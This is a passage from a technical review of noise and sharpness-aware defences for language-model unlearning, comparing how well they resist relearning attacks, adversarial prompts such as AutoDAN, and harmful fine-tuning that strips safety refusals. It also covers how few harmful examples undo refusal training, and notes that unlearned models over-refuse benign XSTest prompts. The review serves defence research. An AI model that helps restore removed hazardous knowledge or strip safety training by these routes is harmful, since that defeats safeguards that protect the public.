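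Whether a model can tolerate this much noise depends on the size of its weights. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. If the weights behave like random numbers of typical size s, the noise adds an error of about σ/s relative to that sum. For s = 0.02, the error is 5% at σ = 0.001, 50% at σ = 0.01, and 500% at σ = 0.1. Trained weights have more structure than random numbers, so a real model may tolerate noise somewhat better, but the errors also build up over 32 layers.

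If a developer instead rescales the noise to a total length of 0.01, each weight moves by only about 0.00000012. The loss then rises on average by half of 0.01² times the average curvature. For the loss to rise by even 0.01, the curvature would have to average 200 over all 7.2 billion directions. The single sharp direction in the earlier example with 1,000 weights had a curvature of only 100.

Noise this small may also disappear in rounding. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, can represent values near 0.01 only in steps of about 0.00006. Adding 0.00000012 to such a weight leaves it unchanged. SAM's perturbation would also mostly vanish, except at weights that are very close to zero or have unusually large gradients. Keeping the weights in a 32-bit format while adding the perturbation avoids the problem.

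It is unclear which kind of scaling produced the published results. The front page of OPTML-Group's *Unlearn-Smooth* (2025), the paper's code repository, links to the unlearned models but does not explain how the noise is normalized. The code might use σ as the standard deviation for each weight, fix the total length of the noise vector, or rescale the noise separately within each weight matrix. At 0.01, noise on each weight might badly damage the model, while noise of that total length should hardly affect it. The low end of the search range, read as a standard deviation per weight, seems the most plausible, but this is a guess based on the arithmetic. Anyone repeating the experiment should record both σ and the length of the noise vector.

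#### Too little and too much

When the noise is too small, the gradients at the noisy copies are almost the same as the gradient at θ, so the developer does several times the computation of plain NPO for nearly the same update.

Too much noise can prevent unlearning. Suppose the noise damages a copy so badly that it guesses uniformly among 32,000 tokens, the word pieces from which a model builds text. It then gives a passage of 100 tokens a log-probability of about −1,037. If the original model gave the passage −200, then with β = 0.1 the NPO factor is practically zero. The copy's forget gradient therefore vanishes, and only the retain gradient moves the weights. The smoothed forget loss could look excellent even though the noise-free model has not unlearned the passage.

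A developer can guard against this by adding noise to the original model before unlearning and checking whether the noisy copies can still predict the forget texts. If they can't, σ is too large for NPO. During training, the forget loss at the unperturbed weights is worth tracking alongside the noisy average, since the developer will release the unperturbed weights.

Fan and colleagues tested different perturbation sizes for SAM, but not for random noise. They tried radii of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 on the Books part of MUSE, and 0.01 worked best. Three values across a hundredfold range give only a rough estimate of the best radius, and only for that dataset. The result also can't be used to set σ, because SAM perturbs the weights along the forget gradient. A step in that direction tends to bring the forgotten text back, whereas heavy random noise tends to destroy it along with everything else.

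### The number of draws and the cost

Each noise draw requires another gradient of the forget loss. Counting one forward and backward pass over a batch as one gradient, a run of 125 steps costs:

| Method | Forget gradients per step | Retain gradients per step | Total for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NPO | 1 | 1 | 250 |
| NPO with one noise draw | 1 | 1 | 250 |
| NPO with SAM | 2 | 1 | 375 |
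| NPO with one pair of opposite draws | 2 | 1 | 375 |
| NPO with three noise draws | 3 | 1 | 500 |

With three draws, unlearning with noise takes twice as much compute as plain NPO and a third more than SAM. Some of the extra compute need not add time, because the three noisy gradients are independent and can be computed on separate machines. SAM must finish its first gradient before starting its second.

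The extra draws make the gradient steadier. The random sideways push Hδ shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so three draws reduce it by a factor of 1.7. In the earlier two-weight valley, the push would still be about 115 times as large as the drift towards flatter ground, down from 200 times.

The paired noise that Zhang and colleagues tested on image classifiers cancels this push entirely and needs only two gradients. It looks like a better use of compute for unlearning than three independent draws, although the evidence comes from a different task.

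Splitting the forget batch into three parts and giving each part its own noise takes less compute than three passes over the full batch, because the model processes no more text than in plain NPO. The gradient is still correct on average, but it is noisier than with three full passes.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. A noise vector for 7.2 billion weights takes 14.4 GB at 16 bits per entry and 28.8 GB at 32 bits. A program can instead save only the random seed and regenerate the vector to subtract it. However, adding and then subtracting noise in a 16-bit format does not always restore the exact starting weights, and these errors could build up over hundreds of draws. Keeping a clean copy of the weights prevents this but uses more memory.

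### Which weights to perturb

An attacker with the weights can train every layer, so the natural default is to add noise to every layer. A method that updates only a few layers can still do this by adding noise to the whole model at each training step and computing gradients only for the layers that the developer wants to change.

Smoothing has a limited effect on RMU, whose forget loss usually measures the activations at layer 7. Smoothing can make that loss flat in the first seven layers, but noise in layers 8 to 32 doesn't affect the loss. NPO's loss depends on the model's output, so noise in any layer affects it.

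Perturbing fewer layers at the same σ makes the noise vector shorter but leaves the noise on each weight equally strong. Three of Zephyr's layers contain about 650 million weights, so at σ = 0.01 the noise has a typical length of about 255, compared with 850 for the whole model. If the developer fixes the total length instead, restricting the noise to three layers makes it more than three times as strong on each weight.

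A single σ also treats all weights alike, even though a change of 0.001 may be trivial for one matrix and large for another. The developer could scale the noise to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. With a separate noise scale σᵢ for each weight, the curvature penalty becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 H_{ii}$$

Making the noise proportional to the weights also prevents a developer from creating apparent flatness by rescaling. If a matrix becomes ten times larger, σᵢ² becomes a hundred times larger, which cancels the hundredfold fall in curvature.

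### Noise on the forget loss or on both losses

Fan and colleagues perturb the weights only for the forget loss. They compute the retain loss on the unperturbed weights, so its gradient maintains the abilities of the model that the developer will release.

Smoothing the retain loss too would make the retained abilities more stable when the weights change. That could be a drawback for a published model, because a flat retain loss lets an attacker change the weights more without breaking the model. With three draws, smoothing both losses would also require six gradients per step instead of four.

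A provider who plans to run the model with noise has more reason to smooth both losses. Users then see only noisy copies, so both the model's abilities and its forgetting have to persist under noise.

The choice of losses also affects how much retain training the model needs. Earlier work had shown that SAM helps a model avoid memorizing noise in its training data (a different kind of noise from the perturbations here). *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* finds that SAM loses this property when it fits the forget set. It also finds that SAM needs a weaker retain signal than ordinary gradient descent to maintain performance, which leaves room to put more weight on forgetting. A developer who switches from plain unlearning to SAM should therefore search for λ again. The same precaution makes sense for random noise, although the paper does not analyse that case.

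### Noise on the activations

Researchers have also used Gaussian noise in unlearning to solve a problem that arises without an attack. Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found that unlearned models fail on ordinary questions that contain a word from the forget set. Their method, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), adds noise to activations rather than to weights.

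One of their sample questions asks what happens when a lesion compresses the facial nerve. They replace one of the wrong answers with the name of a coronavirus, which should not make the question harder. The original Zephyr model scored 59.8% on a version of MMLU altered in this way. After unlearning with one variant of NPO, it scored 29.4% on the altered version but still 55.8% on the unaltered one.

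Huu-Tien and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Unlearning trains the model to respond to texts it should forget with disrupted activations or unlikely outputs. The model learns to associate this response with individual words in those texts, so one of them is enough to disrupt an answer about something else.

RNA changes the retain loss. Most unlearning methods already run each retain text through a frozen copy of the original model and train the new model to match its activations or outputs. RNA adds Gaussian noise to the frozen copy's activations at one layer (layer 7 in the experiments) and uses the result as the target. This needs no extra passes through the model. The noise setting ν, tuned between 0.01 and 0.1, is a variance, so the standard deviation runs from 0.1 to about 0.32. These values apply to activations and can't be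 used to choose σ for noise on the weights.

With RMU, the noise does not change what the retain loss aims for on average. If z is the new model's activation vector, $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the frozen copy's, and n the number of entries, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z - (z_{\mathrm{ref}} + \delta)\|^2 = \|z - z_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2 + n\nu$$

The last term is a constant, so the best z is still $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Any benefit has to come from the randomness of the individual training steps. Noise on the weights, by contrast, changes the average loss wherever the curvature varies.

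The paper's theoretical guarantee is weak. It approximates the probability that an RNA model resists the disturbance from a forget word as

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1 + \frac{\|g^{\mathrm{per}}\|}{\|g\|}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

Here η is the variance of the disturbance (no longer the learning rate), and the two gradients measure the model's sensitivity with and without the forget word. If the variances are equal and the gradients have the same length, the probability is about 35%. It cannot exceed 50% however large ν becomes. The proof also assumes that the trained model's activations equal those of the ordinary unlearned model plus random noise, but RNA adds noise only to the training targets.

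The experiments make a better case. Huu-Tien and colleagues tested RNA with nine unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. For Zephyr, they report accuracy on the altered MMLU and on WMDP, where lower means better forgetting:

| Unlearning method | Altered MMLU | Altered MMLU with RNA | WMDP | WMDP with RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
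| RMU | 47.3% | 52.3% | 28.2% | 29.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 43.3% | 56.6% | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| NPO, first retain loss | 29.4% | 48.0% | 27.2% | 27.7% |
| NPO, second retain loss | 43.2% | 46.3% | 26.2% | 28.8% |

The retain losses in the two NPO rows penalize different measures of distance from the original model's outputs. Adaptive RMU scales its random target according to the size of the original activations.

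On average, RNA recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy for the three methods that work on activations and about half for the six based on preference training. WMDP accuracy rose slightly in every row of the table, so the model forgot a little less. For one variant of NPO outside the table, weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, did better than RNA. It raised accuracy on the altered MMLU from 33.3% to 45.4%, while RNA reached 41.9%.

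Too much of this noise is harmful, as with weight noise. As ν increased, accuracy on the altered questions first rose and then fell. The preference-based methods tolerated less noise than the methods that work on activations.

RNA is meant to help well-meaning users of a hosted model who, unlike a fine-tuning attacker, cannot see or change its weights. When Huu-Tien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 5 to 1,000 forget samples, the RNA models appeared to relearn faster than the ordinary unlearned ones. They suggest that a smoother loss around the retain texts gives the attacker's optimizer a clearer signal, but they argue this by analogy with other work and did not test it.

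RNA offers no protection here partly because it adds noise to activations rather than weights, but also because it uses that noise in the retain loss rather than the forget loss. Noise on a weight matrix disturbs the activations that the matrix produces. For noise of scale σ and an input x, each output moves by about σ‖x‖. Activation noise could therefore imitate part of a weight change if it were added when computing the forget loss. RNA adds it to the targets of the retain loss, so no step of its training requires the model to keep forgetting when something disturbs it.

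## How much relearning a smoothed model resists

Adding noise to the weights during unlearning slows a relearning attack. But in the main experiment by Fan and colleagues, it slowed the attack less than SAM did, and its advantage over plain NPO shrank when the attacker trained for longer. They used NPO to unlearn on Zephyr-7B-beta and tested the model on the WMDP biology questions. They compared plain NPO with five variants that try to flatten the forget loss in different ways.

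Two of the variants are random smoothing and SAM. A third, curvature regularization, penalizes how much the gradient changes over a short step. A fourth, the gradient penalty, adds the length of the gradient to the loss, which is what SAM does to a first approximation. The fifth averages the weights from successive training steps instead of changing the loss, on the theory that the average lies nearer the middle of a flat region than the weights from any single step.

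Fan and colleagues varied both the number of forget samples and the number of epochs in the attack, and ran five trials. Before any attack, all six models had an unlearning effectiveness of about 0.74, so they started level. Afterwards they did not:

| Unlearning method | 20 samples, one epoch | 20 samples, three epochs |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| NPO with smoothing | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.70 | 0.59 |

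After one epoch, smoothing was 0.08 ahead of plain NPO and 0.05 behind SAM. After three, it was only 0.05 ahead of NPO and 0.17 behind SAM. Curvature regularization, the gradient penalty and weight averaging also did better than smoothing after three epochs. Weight averaging did so without extra gradient computations, whereas smoothing with three noise draws doubles the compute needed for training.

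Adding samples produced a different ranking of the defences from adding epochs. With 40 samples and one epoch, smoothing and SAM tied at 0.50. For SAM, a second set of 20 samples therefore did more damage than two more epochs on the first set. A defence can look strong or mediocre depending on whether the tester adds samples or epochs.

The lead of 0.05 over plain NPO after three epochs is probably real, but it isn't large compared with the measurement error. On about 1,270 questions, the standard error of an accuracy score near 0.6 is about 0.014. The standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 0.02 if their mistakes are independent, and usually less when both answer the same questions. The five trials reduce the influence of a lucky draw of attack data. But if all five start from the same unlearned model, they don't show how much repeating the unlearning would change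 the result.

Smoothing also lowered the MMLU score from 0.44 to 0.41. Plain NPO had already lowered it by about 14 points, so the total loss was about 17 points.

### The share of the unlearning that survives

An effectiveness of 0.42 sounds like more than half of 0.74, but the original model already scores well above zero. A fairer measure is the share of the gain from unlearning that remains after the attack:

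$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{original}}}{E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{original}}}$$

Here E is unlearning effectiveness, measured on the original model, on the unlearned model before the attack and on the same model after it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sharp Minima*, report that the original Zephyr model answers 64.45% of the biology questions correctly, so its effectiveness is about 0.356. Unlearning to 0.74 is then a gain of about 0.384, and the shares are:

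| Unlearning method | One epoch | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 56% | 4% |
| NPO with smoothing | 77% | 17% |
| NPO with SAM | 90% | 61% |

In the tie at 40 samples, about 38% of the gain survived for both smoothing and SAM.

If plain NPO's score falls linearly between the measured points, it reaches 0.65 after about 11 samples and 0.50 after about 34. The smoothed model reaches those scores after 20 and 40. By this rough estimate, the attacker needs 5 to 10 more samples with smoothing. That might matter for someone who has found a handful of relevant passages, but it would hardly slow anyone with access to a library of biology papers.

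### Adversarial prompts

An attacker who can't change the weights may still recover forgotten knowledge with an adversarial prompt, which is text designed to get around the model's training. Fan and colleagues found that models trained with plain NPO were vulnerable to such prompts, while models trained with smoothing or SAM resisted them.

It may seem odd that noise on the weights should help here. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and the adversarial prompt changes the input by e. The output changes by We. Leaving the input alone and adding the matrix

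$$\delta = \frac{(We)\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

to W gives exactly the same output. So for any one input, a change of prompt is equivalent to some change of weights at that layer, and a model that tolerates changes of weights should tolerate some changes of prompt too. The argument has the same gap as the one for relearning, since the attacker chooses e and the noise is random.

A later test doesn't reproduce the benefit, at least for SAM. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Llama-2-7B models faced three kinds of prompt attack after unlearning:

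| Attack | Original model | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request spread over several turns | 24.2% | 21.9% | 24.1% |
| First 20 tokens of the answer supplied by the attacker | 38.6% | 29.5% | 30.7% |
| AutoDAN, an automatic search for adversarial prompts | 17.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The figures are the share of attempts that produced harmful output, so lower is better. SAM was slightly worse than plain NPO every time. Both unlearned models refused every question in XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, while the original model refused 88%, so some of their apparent resistance may be a general tendency to refuse. This comparison suggests that Fan and colleagues' result may not carry over to other set-ups. It used a different model and different attacks from theirs and did not include random smoothing, so it doesn't refute their result.

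Fan and colleagues ran several other tests only with SAM. These covered the two MUSE datasets, relearning on data unrelated to the forget set, and two other unlearning methods, RMU and gradient difference. They tested random smoothing on only one model, with one unlearning method and one subject.

### Smoothing as a baseline on books and news

Lang and colleagues, from the same laboratory, provide a second test of smoothing. Their paper is about the choice of optimizer, but they included random smoothing as a baseline on MUSE. They combined it with NPO and with gradient difference, which performs gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. The attacker fine-tuned each model on forget data for 100 steps. The figures below are knowledge memorization on the forget set after the attack, so lower is better:

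| Training | Books, NPO | Books, gradient difference | News, NPO | News, gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 34.8 | 31.6 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Smoothing | 23.4 | 27.4 | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SAM | 22.5 | 30.4 | 47.6 | 51.3 |
| Zeroth-order | 16.4 | 4.0 | 26.3 | 15.8 |
| Hybrid | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 |

Smoothing beat ordinary training in three of the four columns and was close to SAM in all four. It did better here than in the biology experiment, where SAM was far ahead after three epochs.

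On Books, the original model, which never unlearned anything, scored 59.4 on the knowledge the other models were trained to forget. After the same 100 steps of fine-tuning, it scored only 36.8, because the attack damages the model as well as teaching it. Plain NPO's score of 34.8 is therefore close to full recovery, at about 95% of the attacked original model's score. With smoothing, the figure is about 64%.

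The case for smoothing is weak on News. NPO removed little of the knowledge, lowering the score only from 64.0 to 48.2. The smoothed NPO model started lower, at 43.4, but the attack raised its score by 3.5 points, compared with 1.8 for plain NPO. Its better final score therefore comes from forgetting more before the attack, not from resisting it. With gradient difference, the smoothed model scored 6.5 points lower than the unsmoothed one before the attack and 4.6 points higher after it.

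Smoothing's clearest advantage over SAM was that the model retained more knowledge. On Books with NPO, knowledge of the retain set before the attack was 54.6 with smoothing, 53.7 without it and 35.2 with SAM. On News, the figures were 43.3, 43.4 and 35.2. With gradient difference, however, smoothing cut retained knowledge from 46.0 to 26.8 on Books and from 46.0 to 32.8 on News.

NPO training on Books took 18.1 minutes with smoothing, 18.9 with Adam (plain NPO) and 35.9 with SAM. Several noise draws per step, run one after another, would almost certainly have made smoothing slower than plain NPO, so Lang and colleagues probably used only one. Fan and colleagues used three, so the two papers may not have tested quite the same defence.

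Quantization is a more natural test for random noise because it changes the weights without regard to the forgotten text. After compression to 4 bits, the plain NPO model on Books scored 48.5 for verbatim memorization and the smoothed one 34.5. With gradient difference, smoothing lowered the score much more, from 60.5 to 0.6. On News, smoothing lowered the score from 34.0 to 29.5 with NPO and made almost no difference with gradient difference. SAM did better than smoothing in two of the four cases, so noise was not reliably the better choice even on this test.

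### Zeroth-order and hybrid training

To estimate the gradient from loss values alone, a zeroth-order optimizer moves the weights a little way along a random direction u, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the two losses. Averaging over q directions gives the estimate

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{\ell(\theta + \mu u_i) - \ell(\theta - \mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i$$

Each fraction is the average slope of the loss between the two test points, and multiplying it by $u_i$ gives a step along that direction. If the entries of u are Gaussian, the average of this estimate is exactly the gradient of the loss smoothed with noise scale μ.

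Lang and colleagues chose directions of length one because these make the estimate steadier. The average estimate is then the gradient of a slightly different smoothed loss, divided by the number of weights, and an optimizer that adapts its step size cancels this constant. The smoothing scale matters more. A direction of length one moves the model a distance of μ, whereas Gaussian noise of scale μ on every weight of a 7-billion-weight model moves it about 84,000 times as far. Unless μ is large, the optimizer averages the loss over a very small region. Any extra robustness might then owe little to the smoothing and come instead from random errors in the steps, which are severe when the optimizer samples only a few of billions of directions.

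Zeroth-order training had the lowest or second-lowest score in every column of the table, but these scores do not clearly show that it resisted relearning. On Books with NPO, the model still scored 23.9 on knowledge of the forget set before the attack, while plain NPO scored zero. The attack then lowered that score to 16.4, and lowered knowledge of the retain set from 36.6 to 21.1. On News, it also lowered both scores, from 39.2 to 26.3 on the forget set and from 41.2 to 29.0 on the retain set. The attacker's training settings may have damaged the model, and gentler ones might have recovered more of the forgotten knowledge.

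The hybrid method alternates between Adam and zeroth-order steps, 20 of each at a time on Books, and finishes with a zeroth-order round. Its result on Books is much more convincing. With both unlearning methods, the model scored zero on knowledge of the forget set before and after the attack. With NPO, its score on retained knowledge was 54.8 before the attack and 38.5 after it, so it could still answer other questions. General ability fell, however. The original model averaged 36.2 across three tests of common sense, truthfulness and science, compared with 27.2 for plain NPO and 25.2 for the hybrid.

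Lang and colleagues also tested whether different optimizers find similar solutions. They evaluated models at points along the straight line between the weights of two unlearned models. Scores stayed stable along the whole line between Adam and its low-precision versions, but not between Adam and the zeroth-order optimizer. This suggests that the zeroth-order optimizer finds a different kind of solution, not just a less exact version of Adam's.

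The methods differed in training length and learning rate as well as in optimizer. On Books, the first-order methods ran for one epoch at learning rates up to 0.00001, while the zeroth-order and hybrid methods ran for 1,000 steps at rates up to 0.00005. Earlier work had found that a higher learning rate by itself makes unlearning more robust to quantization. Part of the hybrid's advantage could therefore come from longer training and a higher learning rate.

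On the WMDP biology questions, the attacker fine-tuned Zephyr on 40 forget samples for several epochs. The hybrid resisted relearning better than SAM with both NPO and RMU, but the zeroth-order optimizer alone overtook the hybrid as the number of epochs grew. Lang and colleagues did not include random smoothing in this test, so we can't use it to check Fan and colleagues' figures for smoothing.

### Smoothness in weights and activations together

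PRISM, the method in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, uses SAM for smoothness in the weights and adds smoothness in the activations. The developer first trains a probe, a small classifier that reads one layer's activations and separates harmful from harmless text. The training data includes activations shifted in the direction most likely to cause misclassification, so that small shifts no longer change the probe's output. During unlearning the probe stays fixed, and the model learns to produce activations for forget texts that the probe classifies as harmless. The forget loss is the sum of the loss for this objective and the NPO loss, and SAM flattens it. Finally, PRISM removes the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient, to protect the model's other abilities.

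On the Books part of MUSE, the attacker fine-tuned each model for 50, 75 or 100 steps. Lower scores again mean less recovery:

| Method | Verbatim, 50 steps | Verbatim, 100 steps | Knowledge, 50 steps | Knowledge, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 3.2 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 34.1 |
| NPO with SAM | 3.5 | 15.6 | 0.0 | 35.4 |
| PRISM | 0.7 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 33.0 |
| PRISM without SAM | 4.4 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
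| PRISM without the probe | 1.2 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 41.0 |

PRISM delays the return of exact passages, and removing either kind of smoothness brings more of them back. PRISM has almost no effect on the return of facts. After 100 steps, knowledge of the books had returned to about the same level with PRISM, with SAM and with neither. Removing SAM from PRISM slightly lowered the knowledge score. In a variant where the attacker had 100 samples, PRISM's knowledge score after 100 steps was 37.5, worse than the 33.6 for NPO with SAM.

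A defence that blocks quotations but lets facts return is of little use for hazardous knowledge, though exact passages may matter most for copyright. SAM seems to slow the return of facts on the biology test, so the difference in results may come from the dataset or the length of the attack.

The 100-sample attack also restored knowledge that the developer had meant to keep. For NPO with SAM, the score for knowledge of the retain set rose from 32.8 after unlearning to 61.7 after the attack. Unlearning had evidently suppressed far more than the forget set, and fine-tuning reversed much of that extra suppression.

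PRISM took 11.2 seconds per training step, NPO with SAM took 11.1, and plain NPO took 6.5. The comparison does not include random smoothing.

### StableUN

Wu and colleagues come closer to testing random noise, but they mix it with other perturbations. Their method, StableUN, starts each training step by making a temporary copy of the model that is one unlearning step ahead. It then perturbs this copy in two ways, drawn at random from a pool of four:

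- Gaussian noise on the weights;
- a step of fixed length up the forget gradient, as in SAM;
- a step proportional to that gradient;
- replacing the weights with an average over the last five checkpoints.

StableUN uses the forget loss on the perturbed copies as an extra training signal, which Wu and colleagues call forgetting feedback. A second signal measures the temporary copy's performance on retained data. When the gradients of the two signals conflict, StableUN removes the conflicting part of the forgetting-feedback gradient. Wu and colleagues do not test the Gaussian noise on its own, so its contribution is unknown.

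The StableUN paper reports an average improvement of 14.55% on the WMDP biology questions and 10.07% on cybersecurity under attacks with 20, 40 and 80 forget samples, averaged over five trials. On Books, relearning brought the plain NPO model back to 43.8 for verbatim memorization and 39.6 for knowledge. With StableUN the scores were 15.2 and 18.4, and retained knowledge was slightly better. On News, StableUN reduced verbatim memorization after the attack from 46.7 to 21.5, but knowledge did not improve (50.2 without StableUN and 50.8 with it). PRISM showed a similar pattern.

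Some of the other results look more like broken models than robust ones. Wu and colleagues varied the perturbation size ρ with gradient ascent as the unlearning method:

| ρ | Accuracy after unlearning | Gain from 40 relearning samples | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 30.10% | 9.91 points | 37.48% |
| 0.00000001 | 28.94% | 8.23 points | 37.21% |
| 0.0000001 | 24.36% | 0.12 points | 36.59% |
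| 0.000001 | 24.36% | 0.12 points | 35.84% |
| 0.00001 | 24.36% | 0.00 points | 27.26% |
| 0.0001 | 24.36% | 0.00 points | 25.15% |

In the last row, MMLU accuracy is at the level of guessing. Getting exactly 24.36% at four different settings is also suspicious. A model that answered every question with the same letter would produce this result, and a short attack might well fail to change that letter. One published sample answer, from gradient ascent with StableUN, is two words followed by a long string of commas.

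It's also hard to see how such small perturbations could have this effect. A step of total length 0.0000001 up a gradient of length 1,000 raises the loss by only 0.0001. Yet moving from the smallest ρ to the next cut the attacker's gain from 8.23 points to 0.12. Random variation between training runs might explain some of the drop. Two tables also conflict, with the figures for no feedback and for ρ = 0.0000001 labelled as biology results in one and cybersecurity results in the other.

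The retained-data signal appears to be necessary for preserving general capability. With NPO, forgetting feedback alone cut the attacker's gain from 4.98 points to 0.50, but MMLU fell from 46.8% to 28.6%. Adding the retained-data signal brought MMLU back to 45.4%, and the attacker gained 1.23 points. In this case, the added resistance doesn't seem to come from a general loss of capability.

### Fragile forgetting in the activations

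Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain relearning without appealing to flatness. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vary most. The first few directions, called the dominant components, account for most of the variation, while the remaining minor components each account for very little.

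Unlearning mostly changed the activations along the dominant components. Relearning then reversed those changes first, often by more than 90%, while changes along the minor components largely stayed. Xiao and colleagues derive a formula for this under the assumption that the model behaves almost linearly during training:

$$\text{recovered share along component } k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,s_k^2\,T}$$

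Here $s_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along the component, $T$ is the number of attack steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,s_k^2$ is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one, after 50 steps the attacker has recovered 99% of the change along the dominant component and 5% of the change along the minor one.

Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the mean activation and the strongest components before computing the forget loss. The loss then depends only on what is left, so unlearning acts mostly on the minor components. MCU works with methods that act on activations. They applied it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions. They also combined it with an existing technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes dominant components from the gradient instead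 of the loss.

The attack is more demanding than fine-tuning on 20 samples. The developer unlearns a whole set of facts, the attacker trains on 80% of them, and the test covers the other 20%. Since the two parts overlap as little as possible, a correct answer on the test is likely to come from knowledge that was still in the weights. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where the original model scored 57.6%, the results were:

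| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after the attack | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 10% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 13% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 24% |
| RMU with both | 31.7% | 43.3% | 55% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 6% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 55% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 82% |

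The last column applies the surviving-share formula to these accuracies. MCU alone helps only a little, but adding it to CIR produces large gains. The best combination kept 82% of the unlearning and still scored 64.7% on MMLU, against 65.1% for the original model. NPO with smoothing kept 17% after three epochs on 20 samples and lost a good deal of general ability. The two percentages don't measure the same thing because the models, questions and attacks differ, but the attacker in Xiao and colleagues' test had much more of the data.

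This account may be closely related to the one about flatness. When gradient descent with learning rate η minimizes a quadratic loss, the remaining distance to the minimum along a direction of curvature h shrinks roughly as $e^{-\eta h T}$. The formula for recovery has the same form, with activation variance in place of curvature. Dominant components would then correspond to the sharp directions of the attacker's loss, where training progresses fastest. SAM is meant to reduce the sharpness of the forget loss in its sharp directions. MCU and CIR leave the sharp directions unchanged and put the forgetting where the attacker's training is slow. Random noise on the weights, by contrast, perturbs every direction equally.

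Xiao and colleagues tested SAM as a baseline and found that it, too, separates forget texts from retain texts mainly along the dominant components, where relearning easily reverses the change. They did not test random smoothing.

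## Noise for preserving safety training and skills

Noisy unlearning tries to stop an attacker from restoring what a model has unlearned. With safety training, the developer instead wants to preserve something the model already does, which is refuse harmful requests. Developers also want to preserve skills such as arithmetic or programming, which a model can lose when a customer fine-tunes it for another task. In both cases, the loss to flatten is the ordinary training loss on refusals or general text.

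### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models in random directions and counted how often the models stopped refusing requests from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions. Near the original weights, the models kept refusing. Beyond a certain distance, their safety disappeared almost at once. Peng and colleagues called the safe region the safety basin and found one in all four models.

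The noise was scaled to each layer, so a setting of 0.5 moves a layer by half the length of its weight vector. If a typical weight is about 0.02, this is noise of about 0.01 per weight. Models were completely broken at settings above 0.5.

A wide basin did not protect the models from harmful fine-tuning. Five epochs on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate on AdvBench from 0.2% to 85.2% for LLaMA2-7B-chat and from 2.5% to 89.2% for Vicuna-7B. With 100 examples, both rates exceeded 95%. Peng and colleagues also proposed a safety score, VISAGE, which averages a model's safety over random shifts of the weights. LLaMA2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3, which Peng and colleagues present as evidence that VISAGE predicts the risk from fine-tuning. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and LLaMA2, despite its higher score, still complied with most harmful requests after fine-tuning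 on ten examples.

The basin describes only random directions. *AsFT* (2025) defines it as the set of points, in a plane spanned by two random directions, where the attack success rate stays below a threshold. A fine-tuning run is almost perpendicular to any such plane. Peng and colleagues had to use a different plane, through the original model and two fine-tuned ones, to show the models leaving the basin. In that plane, each epoch of harmful training moved the model closer to the edge of the basin, until it crossed the edge.

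The second fine-tuned model in that plot stayed inside the safety basin. Peng and colleagues trained it on the same 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, and its attack success rate was 0.2%, no higher than before fine-tuning. For Vicuna, the rate was 1.3%. A hosting provider can easily add safe examples to every customer's dataset, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights will leave them out.

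### Scores along random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues extended this work from safety to skills. They measured safety with AdvBench, general knowledge with MMLU, mathematics with GSM8K and programming with HumanEval. They chose a direction δ in weight space, moved the model's weights from θ to θ + αδ for a range of scales α, and ran the four tests at each point. The three kinds of plot differ only in the choice of δ.

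**Random directions.** Each entry of δ is an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation one, so α is the noise scale on each weight. With Qwen2.5-7B, the programming score changed as follows:

| Scale α | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems solved | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

The mathematics and general knowledge scores did not change up to a scale of 0.0015, and the safety score did not change up to 0.001. Chen and colleagues write that scores inside a basin are "literally unchanged". This description fits those three tests better than programming, where the score starts to decline well before it collapses.

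Their formal definition allows for some decline. A model has a σ-basin on a test if

$$S(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[S(\theta + \epsilon)\right] \le \tau$$

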